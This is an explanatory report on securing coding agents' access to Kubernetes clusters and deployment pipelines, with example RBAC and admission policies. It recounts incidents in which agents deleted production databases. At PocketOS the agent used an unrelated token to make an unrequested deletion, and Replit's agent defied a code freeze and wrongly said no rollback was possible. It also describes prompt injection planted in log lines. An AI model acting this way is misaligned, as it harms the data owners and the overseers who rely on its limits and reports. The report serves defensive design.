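# Mediated and sandboxed access for coding agents to deployment and cluster infrastructure

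## Coding agents, clusters and the intermediary between them

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools to read, write, run and deploy software until it judges a task done. A tool is any operation that the program around the model offers it, such as opening a file or running a command. Much of the software behind websites and apps runs on clusters, which are groups of machines that run software as one system and are usually managed by the open-source system Kubernetes. A coding agent interacts with a cluster only if it also deploys its code there and repairs it while it runs. Its owners can give it direct access, which means credentials that let it change the infrastructure itself, or they can require it to go through an intermediary. An intermediary is a component outside the agent that receives its requests, checks them, and carries out or refuses them.

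Agents already draft a large share of new code. More than 40% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026). The number of such drafts rose roughly sixfold over the same period, to about 110 million, which implies that the total number of pull requests more than doubled. People may rewrite or reject these drafts, so the figures don't show how much agent-written code reaches customers. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on the stock-market filing of Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that Claude now writes 90% of its own code.

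Neither figure shows how many agents also deploy the code they write. Research on agents that operate live services is more cautious about giving them authority. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 systems. Fourteen advise a human who then acts, six investigate with read-only access, and two can make changes, both within narrow limits. The audit leaves out general coding agents, so everyday practice may well give agents more authority than the literature describes.

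### One change, from edited file to running service

For example, an online shop's checkout service might start losing orders after a new release. When a customer pays, checkout calls a separate payment service and waits for a response, but the new release retries slow calls immediately and without limit. The retries slow the payment service further, and customers give up. The shop's engineers ask a coding agent to fix the fault and deploy the fix to production, the system that real customers use. The agent needs checkout's source code, somewhere to run it, the logs that show the failures, and a way to deploy a new version to the cluster. It does not need the customer database, the secret key that lets the shop charge cards, or the shop's other services, though all of these are nearby.

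Zhao and colleagues describe a similar incident in which a new release of the payment service fills its memory with stored objects, payment calls slow down, and checkout's retries add to the load. A restart helps temporarily, but only rolling back to the earlier release removes the cause. The two incidents could look much the same from checkout's logs alone, which is one reason to give an agent broader read access than write access.

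Suppose the agent has changed the right file so that checkout waits longer after each failed call and stops retrying after a few failures. The agent opens a pull request, which triggers the build pipeline, a server that compiles the program and runs its tests. Once the tests pass and the change merges, the pipeline packs checkout and its libraries into an image and stores it in a registry. An image is a file from which any machine in the cluster can start an identical copy of the program. Customers are still using the old version at this point.

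Deployment starts with a second, much smaller edit. A text file, the manifest, names the image that checkout should run and the number of copies. The shop uses GitOps, a form of deployment in which changes merge into a repository and a controller makes the cluster match it. The agent therefore opens another pull request, this time to change one version number in the manifest. After the merge, the GitOps controller finds that cluster and repository differ and sends the change to the API server, the Kubernetes component that receives every request to read or change the cluster. The Kubernetes documentation gives the order of events there:

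1. Authentication establishes which user or program sent the request.
2. Authorization settles whether that identity may take this kind of action. The common method is role-based access control (RBAC), rules that say which identity may use which verbs, such as "get" or "delete", on which kinds of resource.
3. Admission control examines the content of the change. An admission policy is a rule at this step that accepts or rejects a change by looking at what it contains.
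4. The API server checks that the object is well formed and writes it to the cluster's data store.

Other components, listed in the Kubernetes overview, then take over. A scheduler assigns each new copy of checkout to a machine. On that machine, the kubelet, an older and simpler kind of agent than a coding agent, makes sure the copy runs. The new checkout starts taking orders and producing telemetry (logs, metrics, traces and events).

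An agent needs both RBAC and admission policy because each can enforce rules the other cannot. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a proposed security design for agents on Kubernetes, gives the example of scaling, which means changing the number of running copies. RBAC can allow or forbid scaling, but it cannot allow scaling while forbidding scaling to zero, which would take checkout offline. An admission policy can, because the request includes the number of copies. Admission control does not act on read requests, so a rule about who may see the card key has to be in RBAC. If a cluster has several authorization modules, approval from any one of them is enough to authorize a request, whereas a single refusal at admission stops it. A permission that someone forgot to remove can therefore widen access unnoticed, while a leftover admission rule can at worst block legitimate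 requests.

With GitOps, the controller sends the checkout change to the API server under its own identity, so rules that name the agent do not apply. The sample admission policy in Podala Narasimha's paper covers only the identities in a part of the cluster set aside for agents. It stops an agent from deleting a running service and returns a message that points to a GitOps pull request, but it would allow the same deletion from the controller. Protection for changes made through GitOps therefore has to come from review before the merge or from an admission policy that applies to every identity.

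The build pipeline is also exposed, before anything reaches the API server. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes pipelines as amplifiers of privilege, because an agent running in a tightly closed container may still trigger a pipeline that holds production credentials. If the agent can also edit the scripts that the pipeline runs, it can use them to do what its own permissions forbid.

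### The agent loop

The model only produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, acts on it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model either replies with a final message, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call. The harness carries out any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so the model's context, the text it works from, grows with every step. When the context gets too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

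Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an agent making a small repair. The agent runs a project's tests, and three fail. It reads the faulty file and the tests, edits the file and runs the tests again. All three pass, and it reports that it has finished. The user's request named the faulty file but did not list these steps. The agent chose each step with the result of the previous one in its context. An agent is more useful than a fixed script because it can respond to what it finds.

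If the harness denies a tool call, the model receives the rejection as that tool's result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying a different approach is helpful when a safe alternative exists, but it also means that closing one route to the cluster can lead the agent to look for another, even when no one intends harm. The operator can cap the number of turns or the cost, but Anthropic's development kit limits neither by default.

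Any tool result can change the agent's next action, so anyone who can write into a tool result can change it too. Prompt injection is text placed in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Suppose the shop's checkout logs the customer's delivery note whenever an order fails. A customer could type into that note an instruction to delete the checkout service, and the agent would read it along with the error messages it was looking for. Podala Narasimha lists log lines among the routes for prompt injection, as well as incident tickets, labels on cluster resources, and tools' descriptions of themselves. If the agent keeps a memory between sessions, an injection can remain there after the task in which it arrived.

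Goel tested this on a small scale, with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that had tools for files, shell commands, web requests and pipelines. Without defences, the agent followed instructions planted in repository files in 90% of runs. In two other set-ups, one with secrets in the agent's environment and one with a pipeline script that sent secrets out, every run ended in unsafe behaviour. Each figure comes from ten runs, the model is no longer current, and Goel designed the scenarios to expose the problem, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often today's agents would behave unsafely. The tests do show that this kind of attack needs no software bug, since every component worked as designed.

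Podala Narasimha argues that "the model is not a security boundary". Training and input filters make misbehaviour less likely, but every guarantee about the cluster should still hold if an attacker has complete control of the agent. The paper offers this as a design argument and measures neither attack rates nor costs. The assumption is harsher than most daily work requires, but it also covers ordinary mistakes, because a control that stops a hijacked agent from deleting checkout also stops an agent that has misread a log.

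### Direct and mediated access

An agent with direct access can reach infrastructure in several ways. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, built agents that used programming libraries, command-line tools, files that declare the desired state of the system, and the cloud provider's web pages. All four methods end in calls to the same provider interface. Removing the command-line tool therefore achieves little if the agent can still use the credential, because a coding agent can write a program that makes the same call.

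With direct access, nobody has to foresee which operations a repair will require, or build and maintain an extra component. But any mistaken or injected step can do everything the credential permits, and agents with such access have deleted production databases. Often nobody decided to grant this access. Goel uses the term "ambient authority" for credentials and network access that are present where the agent runs, so that each command inherits them whether it needs them or not.

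Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. In present-day terms, it shrinks the failure domain, which is everything that a single fault or stolen credential can damage. The principle matters for agents even when there is no attacker. In Goel's experiment, the agent used the shell in 40% of the runs where plain file tools would have been enough.

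The same paper defines complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder applied this to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and they were wary of systems that remember earlier approvals to save time. If an agent tries another way after each refusal, one unchecked path is enough to defeat the checks on all the others.

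The third idea is the confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a computer company that let customers run a compiler. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer without access to the billing file named it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to state which it was using for a given file. An agent with production credentials is in the same position when it acts on a log line, or on a request from an employee who lacks permission to make the change.

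Mediated access applies these ideas by moving the credentials out of the agent's reach. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent has no network route to the API server, and all of its tool calls pass through an intermediary called a gateway. Tool servers sit behind the gateway. These programs offer the agent a fixed set of operations and hold the credentials those operations need, often using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A tool server is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder called a protected subsystem, a set of programs that alone can access certain data and that others can enter only at specified points. Code that the agent writes runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited files, network and privileges.

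For the checkout repair, the tool servers might let the agent read the logs of checkout and the payment service, open pull requests in two repositories, and see whether a deployment succeeded. None of them deletes anything, so the agent has no operation for carrying out the instruction in the delivery note. The intermediary can also require a dry run, which reports what a change would do without making it, or hold an action at an approval gate until a person or another checker allows it. It can keep an audit log of who asked for what, who allowed it and what happened, which the agent cannot alter.

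An intermediary restricts an agent only by restricting the operations it offers. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers the agent's own shell tool and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails. A tool server that runs any cluster command with an administrator's credential in effect gives the agent direct access to the cluster. Even a narrow set of operations can allow harm. An injected instruction that cannot delete checkout may still produce a bad pull request, and a tired reviewer may merge it. The tool server can also become a confused deputy, because it holds the strong credentials and takes requests from an agent that outsiders can influence. It therefore has to check on whose authority a request is made, as well as whether the operation is on its list.

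## What happened when agents had direct access to production

Between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted the production databases of three organizations and, according to Amazon employees, caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud division. The agents were doing ordinary work with permissions that happened to cover the live system, and no attacker was involved. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares the three deletions and found that instructions to the agent failed to prevent the deletion each time, and that the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach.

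### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking and payment software, mainly for car-rental firms. It kept its production database with the hosting company Railway, on a volume, which is a virtual disk. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent, the code editor Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging, a separate environment for rehearsing changes.
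2. It met a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It looked for an API token, a string that authorizes requests to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single delete request with that token. The volume held the production database and its backups, and both were gone in nine seconds.

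When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. Crane calls this a written confession. A model writes such an answer afterward from the text in its context, so the reply is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, although it fits the facts. The agent also quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requests them. Git manages versions of source code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover a request to a hosting company.

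Accounts of the date and the damage differ mainly because they describe different days. Crane, writing on a Saturday, said the deletion happened the previous afternoon and called 23 April the day before the incident, which puts it on Friday 24 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the same date. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, is dated 27 April and reports "significant data loss" in an AI-generated summary.

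That description was accurate when Crane wrote, some 30 hours after the deletion. PocketOS had fallen back on a three-month-old backup, and rental firms were facing customers whose bookings had vanished. On 27 April, however, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). A week later, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) still gave the old backup as the outcome, though it also quoted a Railway employee saying the company had restored the data. The recovery is well supported because both sides announced it, but the evidence that it was complete comes mostly from Railway. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data again,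 and that Railway keeps offsite disaster backups whether or not a customer sets up its own.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had, in effect, unlimited power. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, limited to one workspace, project or environment, and says that this one had access to the whole account because Railway's token page made the broadest option the easiest. Both may be largely right. The narrower tokens cover less of an account, but only the access that users grant to third-party apps comes with a choice of permissions. A staging-only token would have saved the database. But a token for managing a live service's domains would presumably need access to production, and nothing on the list suggests that it would have been unable to delete a volume there.

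The two sides agree about the deletion itself. Railway's dashboard delayed every volume deletion by 48 hours, while its API deleted volumes immediately. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab describes a function that could do either, and that deleted immediately if a request lacked certain fields. Railway's staff knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, a customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

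### Replit

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building by describing what he wanted and letting the agent write the code. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which prohibits changes to the live system, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, said it had panicked at empty query results and run commands without authorization.

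An enforced freeze makes the deployment system reject changes. Lemkin's freeze was only a message to the agent, and SaaStr writes that Replit's architecture offered no way to enforce one. The app also used a single database for development and live data, which Lemkin had not realized. Any agent that could experiment with the app's data could therefore damage live records.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, according to a post reproduced by LatestLY (2025). SaaStr calls the false answer deception, but notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which could explain the error without intent to deceive. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and within days the company began to separate development and production databases automatically.

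### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. On 26 February 2026, he was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources as specified in text files and records what it manages in a state file.

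Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* traces the loss to a series of small decisions. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put the new site into the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, although Claude advised keeping the two separate. The state file was still on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of existing resources and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed, cancelled the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

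While the agent was deleting resources, Grigorev copied over the old Terraform folder so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. It then had trouble deleting resources one by one and said it would run "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything in the state file, because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev read this, thought it was logical and let the command run.

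The deletion removed the database, the network, the load balancers and the automated snapshots. One of the database's tables held 1,943,200 rows. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev's console did not show and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

The agent swapped the state file and chose the command. Grigorev had rejected its advice to keep the systems separate, and had also let it handle the step where a person normally reads Terraform's plan before it takes effect. "This incident was my fault", Grigorev concludes in the post-mortem. According to the post-mortem, the agent may no longer execute commands or write files, and Grigorev reviews every plan and runs it by hand. This is a large change, which contradicts Chandler's statement that none of Grigorev's later precautions involved changes to the agent.

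### Kiro at Amazon Web Services

The AWS outage is the hardest to reconstruct, because no outsider has published the internal review and the company disputes press accounts of the event. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report, relies on four people familiar with the matter. They said that in mid-December 2025 engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment." One system was down for 13 hours. Employees also said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had skipped the usual step of asking a second person to approve the change.

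Amazon answered that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon did not address whether Kiro deleted the environment. It had told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which fits the employees' description of an agent that inherited an engineer's permissions.

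The accounts differ more on a second outage, which employees linked to Amazon Q Developer, an older Amazon assistant. Amazon first told the newspaper that both cases were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In a later statement, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

### Which control would have stopped each incident

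The table covers four controls, each considered on its own. The judgements are inferences from the accounts above, and those about Kiro are the least certain.

| Incident | Narrower credential | Separate environments | Confirmation by a person | Backups elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Yes, if the token had allowed only domain changes | Not alone: staging existed, but the token also reached production | Yes, if the agent could not confirm on its own | No, but rental firms would have kept their bookings |
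| Replit | Not while test and live data shared one database | Yes | Yes, if the platform had enforced it | No, and a rollback restored the data anyway |
| DataTalks.Club | Yes, if it could not delete the course platform | Yes, with a separate Terraform setup and account | Doubtful: Grigorev saw the command coming | No, but the outage would have been shorter |
| Kiro | Probably, with a narrower role | Unclear | Probably, with a second engineer's approval | No, and neither side reports lost data |

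A narrower credential alone would probably have prevented three of the four incidents. This only works if test and live data are in separate databases, because no permission can protect live data from an agent that has to write test data to the same database. Confirmation is less reliable than it looks in the table. Grigorev was at the keyboard and would probably have approved a prompt that only named the command, though a list of the resources about to be deleted might have prompted a second look.

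Whether the three organizations recovered their deleted data depended on backups. In all three cases, the owner did not know at first that a usable copy existed. The agent told Lemkin there was none, Grigorev could not see the snapshot, and Crane waited more than a day for an answer from Railway.

### Model, user or platform

Crane's post blames Cursor and Railway. Alvim (2026) replies angrily in *Bad Vibes*, arguing that Crane made the decisions that lost the data and is trying to shift responsibility to a glorified autocomplete, which can no more confess than a pocket calculator can. Amazon makes a similar but milder argument about Kiro.

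People also cause such accidents without agents. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund worth $124 billion, and only a third-party backup saved the data (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*, 2024). On 5 May 2026, a Railway customer accidentally deleted the wrong volume. In the support thread *Postgres DB Recovery*, shawn-gay (2026) asked whether a backup existed, and Railway's bot answered that a link in the customer's email would restore the volume within 48 hours. The delay that rescued this customer would also have rescued PocketOS. If people and agents make the same mistakes, that is a reason for platforms to have these controls.

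The agents' own behavior also seems to have contributed. The agent at PocketOS used a credential it had not been given for the task to make a deletion nobody had requested. Abdelwahab argues that people know why they are running a command and tend to stop and ask for help after a mistake, while agents tend to keep going. Railway has an interest in that view, but independent evidence is consistent with it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 confirmed safety failures from GitHub issue trackers and found that the most consequential ones arose during ordinary tasks. The causes included agents misunderstanding their environment and putting the appearance of success before correct execution. The presence of an agent can also change what people do. AWS employees said that engineers there skipped an approval they would normally have sought.

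Crane stresses that PocketOS had paid for a top model and written explicit safety rules. According to Chandler, Claude Opus 4.6 had been Anthropic's flagship until about the middle of that month. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, made a similar mistake in July 2026 when it confused a production database with a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Better models may well make these errors rarer, but nobody has published figures showing by how much.

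Calling an incident "user error" also gives little guidance on what to change. Amazon used the label and then made peer review mandatory for production access. Railway delayed deletions, Replit split its databases, and Grigorev took away the agent's permission to run commands. All of these measures changed the safeguards around the model, partly because Railway and Grigorev could not change the model itself. Their choice of remedy therefore doesn't show that the model played no part in the failures.

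### How often this happens

The four publicized cases don't show how often agents with direct access to production cause damage. They became public because two founders posted on social media, one wrote a post-mortem, and some employees talked to a newspaper. Nobody knows how many agents had similar access and did no harm, or how many deletions went undisclosed. The cases also don't show whether agents make such mistakes more often than people, since that would require knowing how many operations each performed.

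Larger collections also depend on what people disclose, so their totals can rise with press attention as well as with actual harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records of events disclosed since 2022, and separates harm that someone suffered, as in the Replit case, from attacks that researchers only demonstrated. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells AI security products, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker.

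Incident collections rarely include cases in which an agent used dangerous access without causing harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes an anonymized case of three developers who had turned off approval prompts for each command on machines that held credentials for production databases. Two of their agents ran DROP TABLE, which deletes a database table, on production systems. Both tables were scratch copies that the developers meant to rebuild, so the company lost nothing and did not treat the events as security incidents. On a different task, the same agents could have deleted real data. The paper does not estimate how common this is.

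Surveys by software vendors report much higher numbers:

- Undo, which sells debugging tools, asked 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies. In the previous six months, 81% had seen a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*.
- Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026) draws on 500 American respondents. Qodo sells tools for reviewing code.
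- New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) found that 78% report more incidents once AI-generated code ships. New Relic sells monitoring software.

Each sponsor sells a remedy for the problem it measured. The questions also concern faulty code that AI tools wrote, which can cause an outage even if no agent had production credentials. A large company that had at least one incident in six months may have had one or fifty, among thousands of changes.

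Survey respondents also have to decide what counts as linked to AI, which can be hard, as outages at Amazon's retail business show. In *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off* (2026), Ars Technica reported that a March 2026 briefing note for an internal meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a run of outages. The reference was deleted before the meeting, according to CNBC reporting cited in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon then said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed wrong advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Respondents could classify that incident as either an AI incident or an engineer's mistake.

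## Setting permissions and keeping credentials from the agent

A narrower credential would probably have prevented three of the four incidents above. To decide how narrow to make it, a system's owners need to list what the agent could do there. Podala Narasimha sorts an agent's tools by risk. Some only observe, for example by reading logs. Some propose a change for a person to review, and others act directly on a running system. The strictest limits apply to destructive actions. The table follows that scheme, with examples from the checkout repair.

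| Kind of action | Checkout example | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read logs and deployment status | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose | Open a pull request, do a dry run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges |
| Act | Change the number of copies | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice to the team | After approval |
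| Destroy | Delete checkout | After approval | After approval | Refused |

Podala Narasimha has not tested these settings, and some may look too strict. But a second opinion is worth having even on a change that sounds harmless, such as adding copies of checkout. In the incident described earlier, each new copy would send more retries to the struggling payment service.

An action belongs in the row for the most harmful thing it can do, and its name is a poor guide to that. Scaling from three copies to five is an ordinary action, but scaling to zero belongs with deletion. Starting a build pipeline that can deploy to production counts as acting on production, and Goel warns that an agent can chain such triggers and so bypass an approval step. Even a dry run needs care, because Kubernetes requires the same permission for it as for the real change. Credentials should also be judged by the most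 harmful thing they allow. Crane created the PocketOS token to manage domains, but it could also be used to delete a volume.

### A role for the checkout repair

Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, which are named compartments for related objects. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* recommends granting permissions within one namespace wherever possible. If checkout has its own namespace, a role for its repair could look like this:

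```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: checkout-repair
  namespace: checkout
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log", "events"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments", "replicasets"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments/scale"]
  resourceNames: ["checkout"]
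  verbs: ["get", "update", "patch"]
```

A pod is one running copy of a program, and a deployment is the object that keeps the right number of copies running. The first two rules allow reading. The third allows changing the number of copies, but only for the deployment named "checkout". RBAC rules can only grant access, so anything the role does not list is denied unless another role grants it. In a mediated design, the tool server that makes the calls has this role, and the agent has no role in the cluster. A second, smaller role in the payment service's namespace would let the tool server read that service's logs.

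The role cannot edit the deployment, since new versions of checkout arrive through GitOps. Withholding this permission also helps protect secrets. The Kubernetes guide warns that anyone who may create workloads in a namespace can in effect read its secrets, because a new pod can mount them. The pod can also run as any service account (an identity for programs) in that namespace. Permission to edit an existing deployment has much the same effect. If the card key were in checkout's namespace, an agent with edit permission could change the deployment to mount the key and print it to the logs, which the agent may read. The key should therefore stay with the payment service, in a different namespace.

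Restarting a deployment raises the same problem, because the standard restart command edits the deployment. RBAC cannot allow that edit while forbidding others. If the shop wants its agent to restart checkout, it can be safer to give the edit permission to a tool server whose only available edit is a restart than to give it to the agent.

### Permissions that lead to others

Some permissions let their holder gain further permissions. For this reason, Podala Narasimha excludes access to secrets and RBAC objects, remote execution in pods, and token creation from agents' roles. The Kubernetes guide lists several other such permissions that are easier to overlook.

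| Permission to withhold | What the holder gains |
|---|---|
| Get, list or watch secrets | The contents of the secrets, since even a list includes them |
| Run commands in a pod | Whatever files and credentials that pod has |
| Create service account tokens | The rights of another identity |
| Edit roles and bindings, or use the verbs "escalate", "bind" and "impersonate" | Rights the holder did not have |
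| Change a namespace's labels | Possibly looser security and network rules |
| Get "nodes/proxy" | Commands in every pod on a machine |

The permission in the last row matters for agents that read telemetry, because administrators routinely grant it to monitoring tools as read-only access. In early 2026, security researchers showed that anyone with this permission can run commands in any pod on the machines they can reach. Kubernetes (2026) traced this to a mismatch between two protocols. A WebSocket connection, which can carry commands, opens with an HTTP GET request, and the kubelet treats that as the verb "get". Such commands also bypass admission control and the audit log. Version 1.36 of Kubernetes made finer permissions for the kubelet generally available, so monitoring tools should no longer need the broad permission, but an agent that takes over an older tool's role may still inherit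 it.

Wildcards in Kubernetes roles are risky because a role that covers "all resources" also covers any new kinds of object that users add later.

### What RBAC cannot express

RBAC cannot single out scaling to zero because it authorizes requests based on their metadata, which includes the requester, the verb, and the object's kind, namespace and name. The number of copies is in the request body, which RBAC never receives. *KEP-5681* (Käldström, 2025), a proposal to extend Kubernetes authorization, gives two reasons for this design. Decoding the body of a request that the server will refuse wastes memory and processing time, which an attacker could exploit to overload the server. Other components may also change the object before the server stores it, so an early check could approve something different from the final version.

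The rule against scaling to zero therefore has to be an admission policy. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes the built-in kind, which the API server evaluates itself. Its rules are short expressions that must come out true. For checkout, the central part could be:

```yaml
matchConditions:
- name: checkout-tool-server
  expression: "request.userInfo.username == 'system:serviceaccount:agent-tools:checkout-tools'"
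validations:
- expression: "request.operation != 'DELETE'"
  message: "Deletion is blocked here. Use a pull request."
- expression: "request.operation == 'DELETE' || (has(object.spec.replicas) && object.spec.replicas > 0)"
  message: "Checkout must keep at least one copy."
```

The complete policy also lists the objects to check (here, deployments and their scale setting) and the operations (create, update and delete). The policy has no effect until a second object, a binding, connects it to part of the cluster and sets what happens when a request breaks a rule. The binding can deny the request, warn the requester or add a note to the audit log. If the API server cannot evaluate a rule because of an error, it rejects the request by default.

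The match condition names the tool server because the API server receives requests under the tool server's identity. Podala Narasimha's architecture keeps the tool servers outside the agents' namespace, so copying the paper's sample policy unchanged would leave the tool servers' requests unchecked.

The last rule also differs from the sample in rejecting requests that omit the number of copies. Kubernetes may leave the number out of a scale request when it is zero, and the sample would then admit the request it is meant to stop. Either version needs a trial on a test cluster, with a real attempt to scale to zero. Neither would stop an agent from deploying a version of checkout that crashes on start, which would also take the shop offline.

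The role does not grant deletion in the first place, so the policy's first rule is a backup in case someone later widens the role. Scaling is different. RBAC has to grant more than the owners want, and the policy takes part of it back. Käldström lists the costs of this arrangement:

- Administrators have to name the same identity in two places and keep the two in step.
- The policy must be active before the role grants the permission, and must outlast it on removal. Otherwise there is a gap in which the agent can scale to zero.
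- The command that lists a user's permissions does not show the restriction, so the user or agent discovers it only through a refusal.
- Anyone who may create admission policies can block every write to the cluster with a single faulty rule, so few people should have that right.

Under Käldström's proposal, an authorizer could approve a request on the condition that the number is above zero, and the API server would check that condition later. The proposal lists version 1.37, released in August 2026, for its first alpha, so production clusters will rely on the two-part arrangement for some time. The same version brought a related safeguard to beta. According to Cloud Native Now's *Kubernetes v1.37 Enhances Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2026), the API server can now load admission policies from files at startup, which closes a window in which someone with administrative permissions could bypass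 them.

### An identity for each agent

These rules all refer to identities. If two agents share an identity, that identity's role has to cover both agents' jobs, and the audit log cannot show which agent made a change. Podala Narasimha therefore gives every agent, and every class of tool server, its own service account. Kubernetes places a service account token inside each pod by default. Podala Narasimha turns this off for pods that do not call the API server, especially sandboxes that run generated code.

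If a program needs a token, the token should expire soon and work for only one recipient. For cloud services outside the cluster, workload identity replaces stored keys. The cluster confirms the identity of the program's service account, and the cloud provider issues a short-lived credential. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all support this for their managed Kubernetes services. The platform team should control the link between the service account and its cloud identity. If an annotation on the service account sets that link, an agent that can edit its own namespace may be able to give itself more cloud access.

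A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but it does little against the agent's own mistakes. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, took nine seconds. An agent with short-lived tokens therefore still needs a narrow role.

Most tokens are also bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, from any machine. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes tying them to a key that cannot leave the computer's secure hardware, so that a copied token is useless elsewhere. A person would sign a statement of which services and actions the agent may use and until when, and would approve risky actions from a separate device. The design builds on existing standards, but Ganesan has not yet fully implemented it. It also does not address attackers with administrator rights on the developer's machine.

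### Acting for a user

An agent with its own identity can still become a confused deputy. Suppose a member of the shop's marketing team, who may not change checkout, asks the agent to add copies before a sale. If the tool server considers only the agent's permissions, it will do so. Token exchange, part of the OAuth family of login standards, prevents this in three steps:

1. The employee's token reaches the gateway together with the request.
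2. The gateway exchanges it for a narrower token that names the employee as the subject and the agent as the actor.
3. The tool server allows the call only if both of them may make it.

The token only carries the two names, so the tool server has to do the comparison in the third step. If the server checks only the actor, the exchange has no benefit. Goel notes that such tokens also need infrastructure to manage them and can complicate work when their scope is too narrow.

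Kubernetes impersonation lets one identity make API server calls as another. In its original form, a tool server that may impersonate an engineer can do everything that engineer can. Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* describes a constrained form, in beta and on by default since version 1.36. The tool server needs one permission to impersonate the engineer and another for each action, such as listing pods in a single namespace. The engineer must also have permission to list pods there, so the tool server can do only what both sets of permissions allow. The audit log records both identities.

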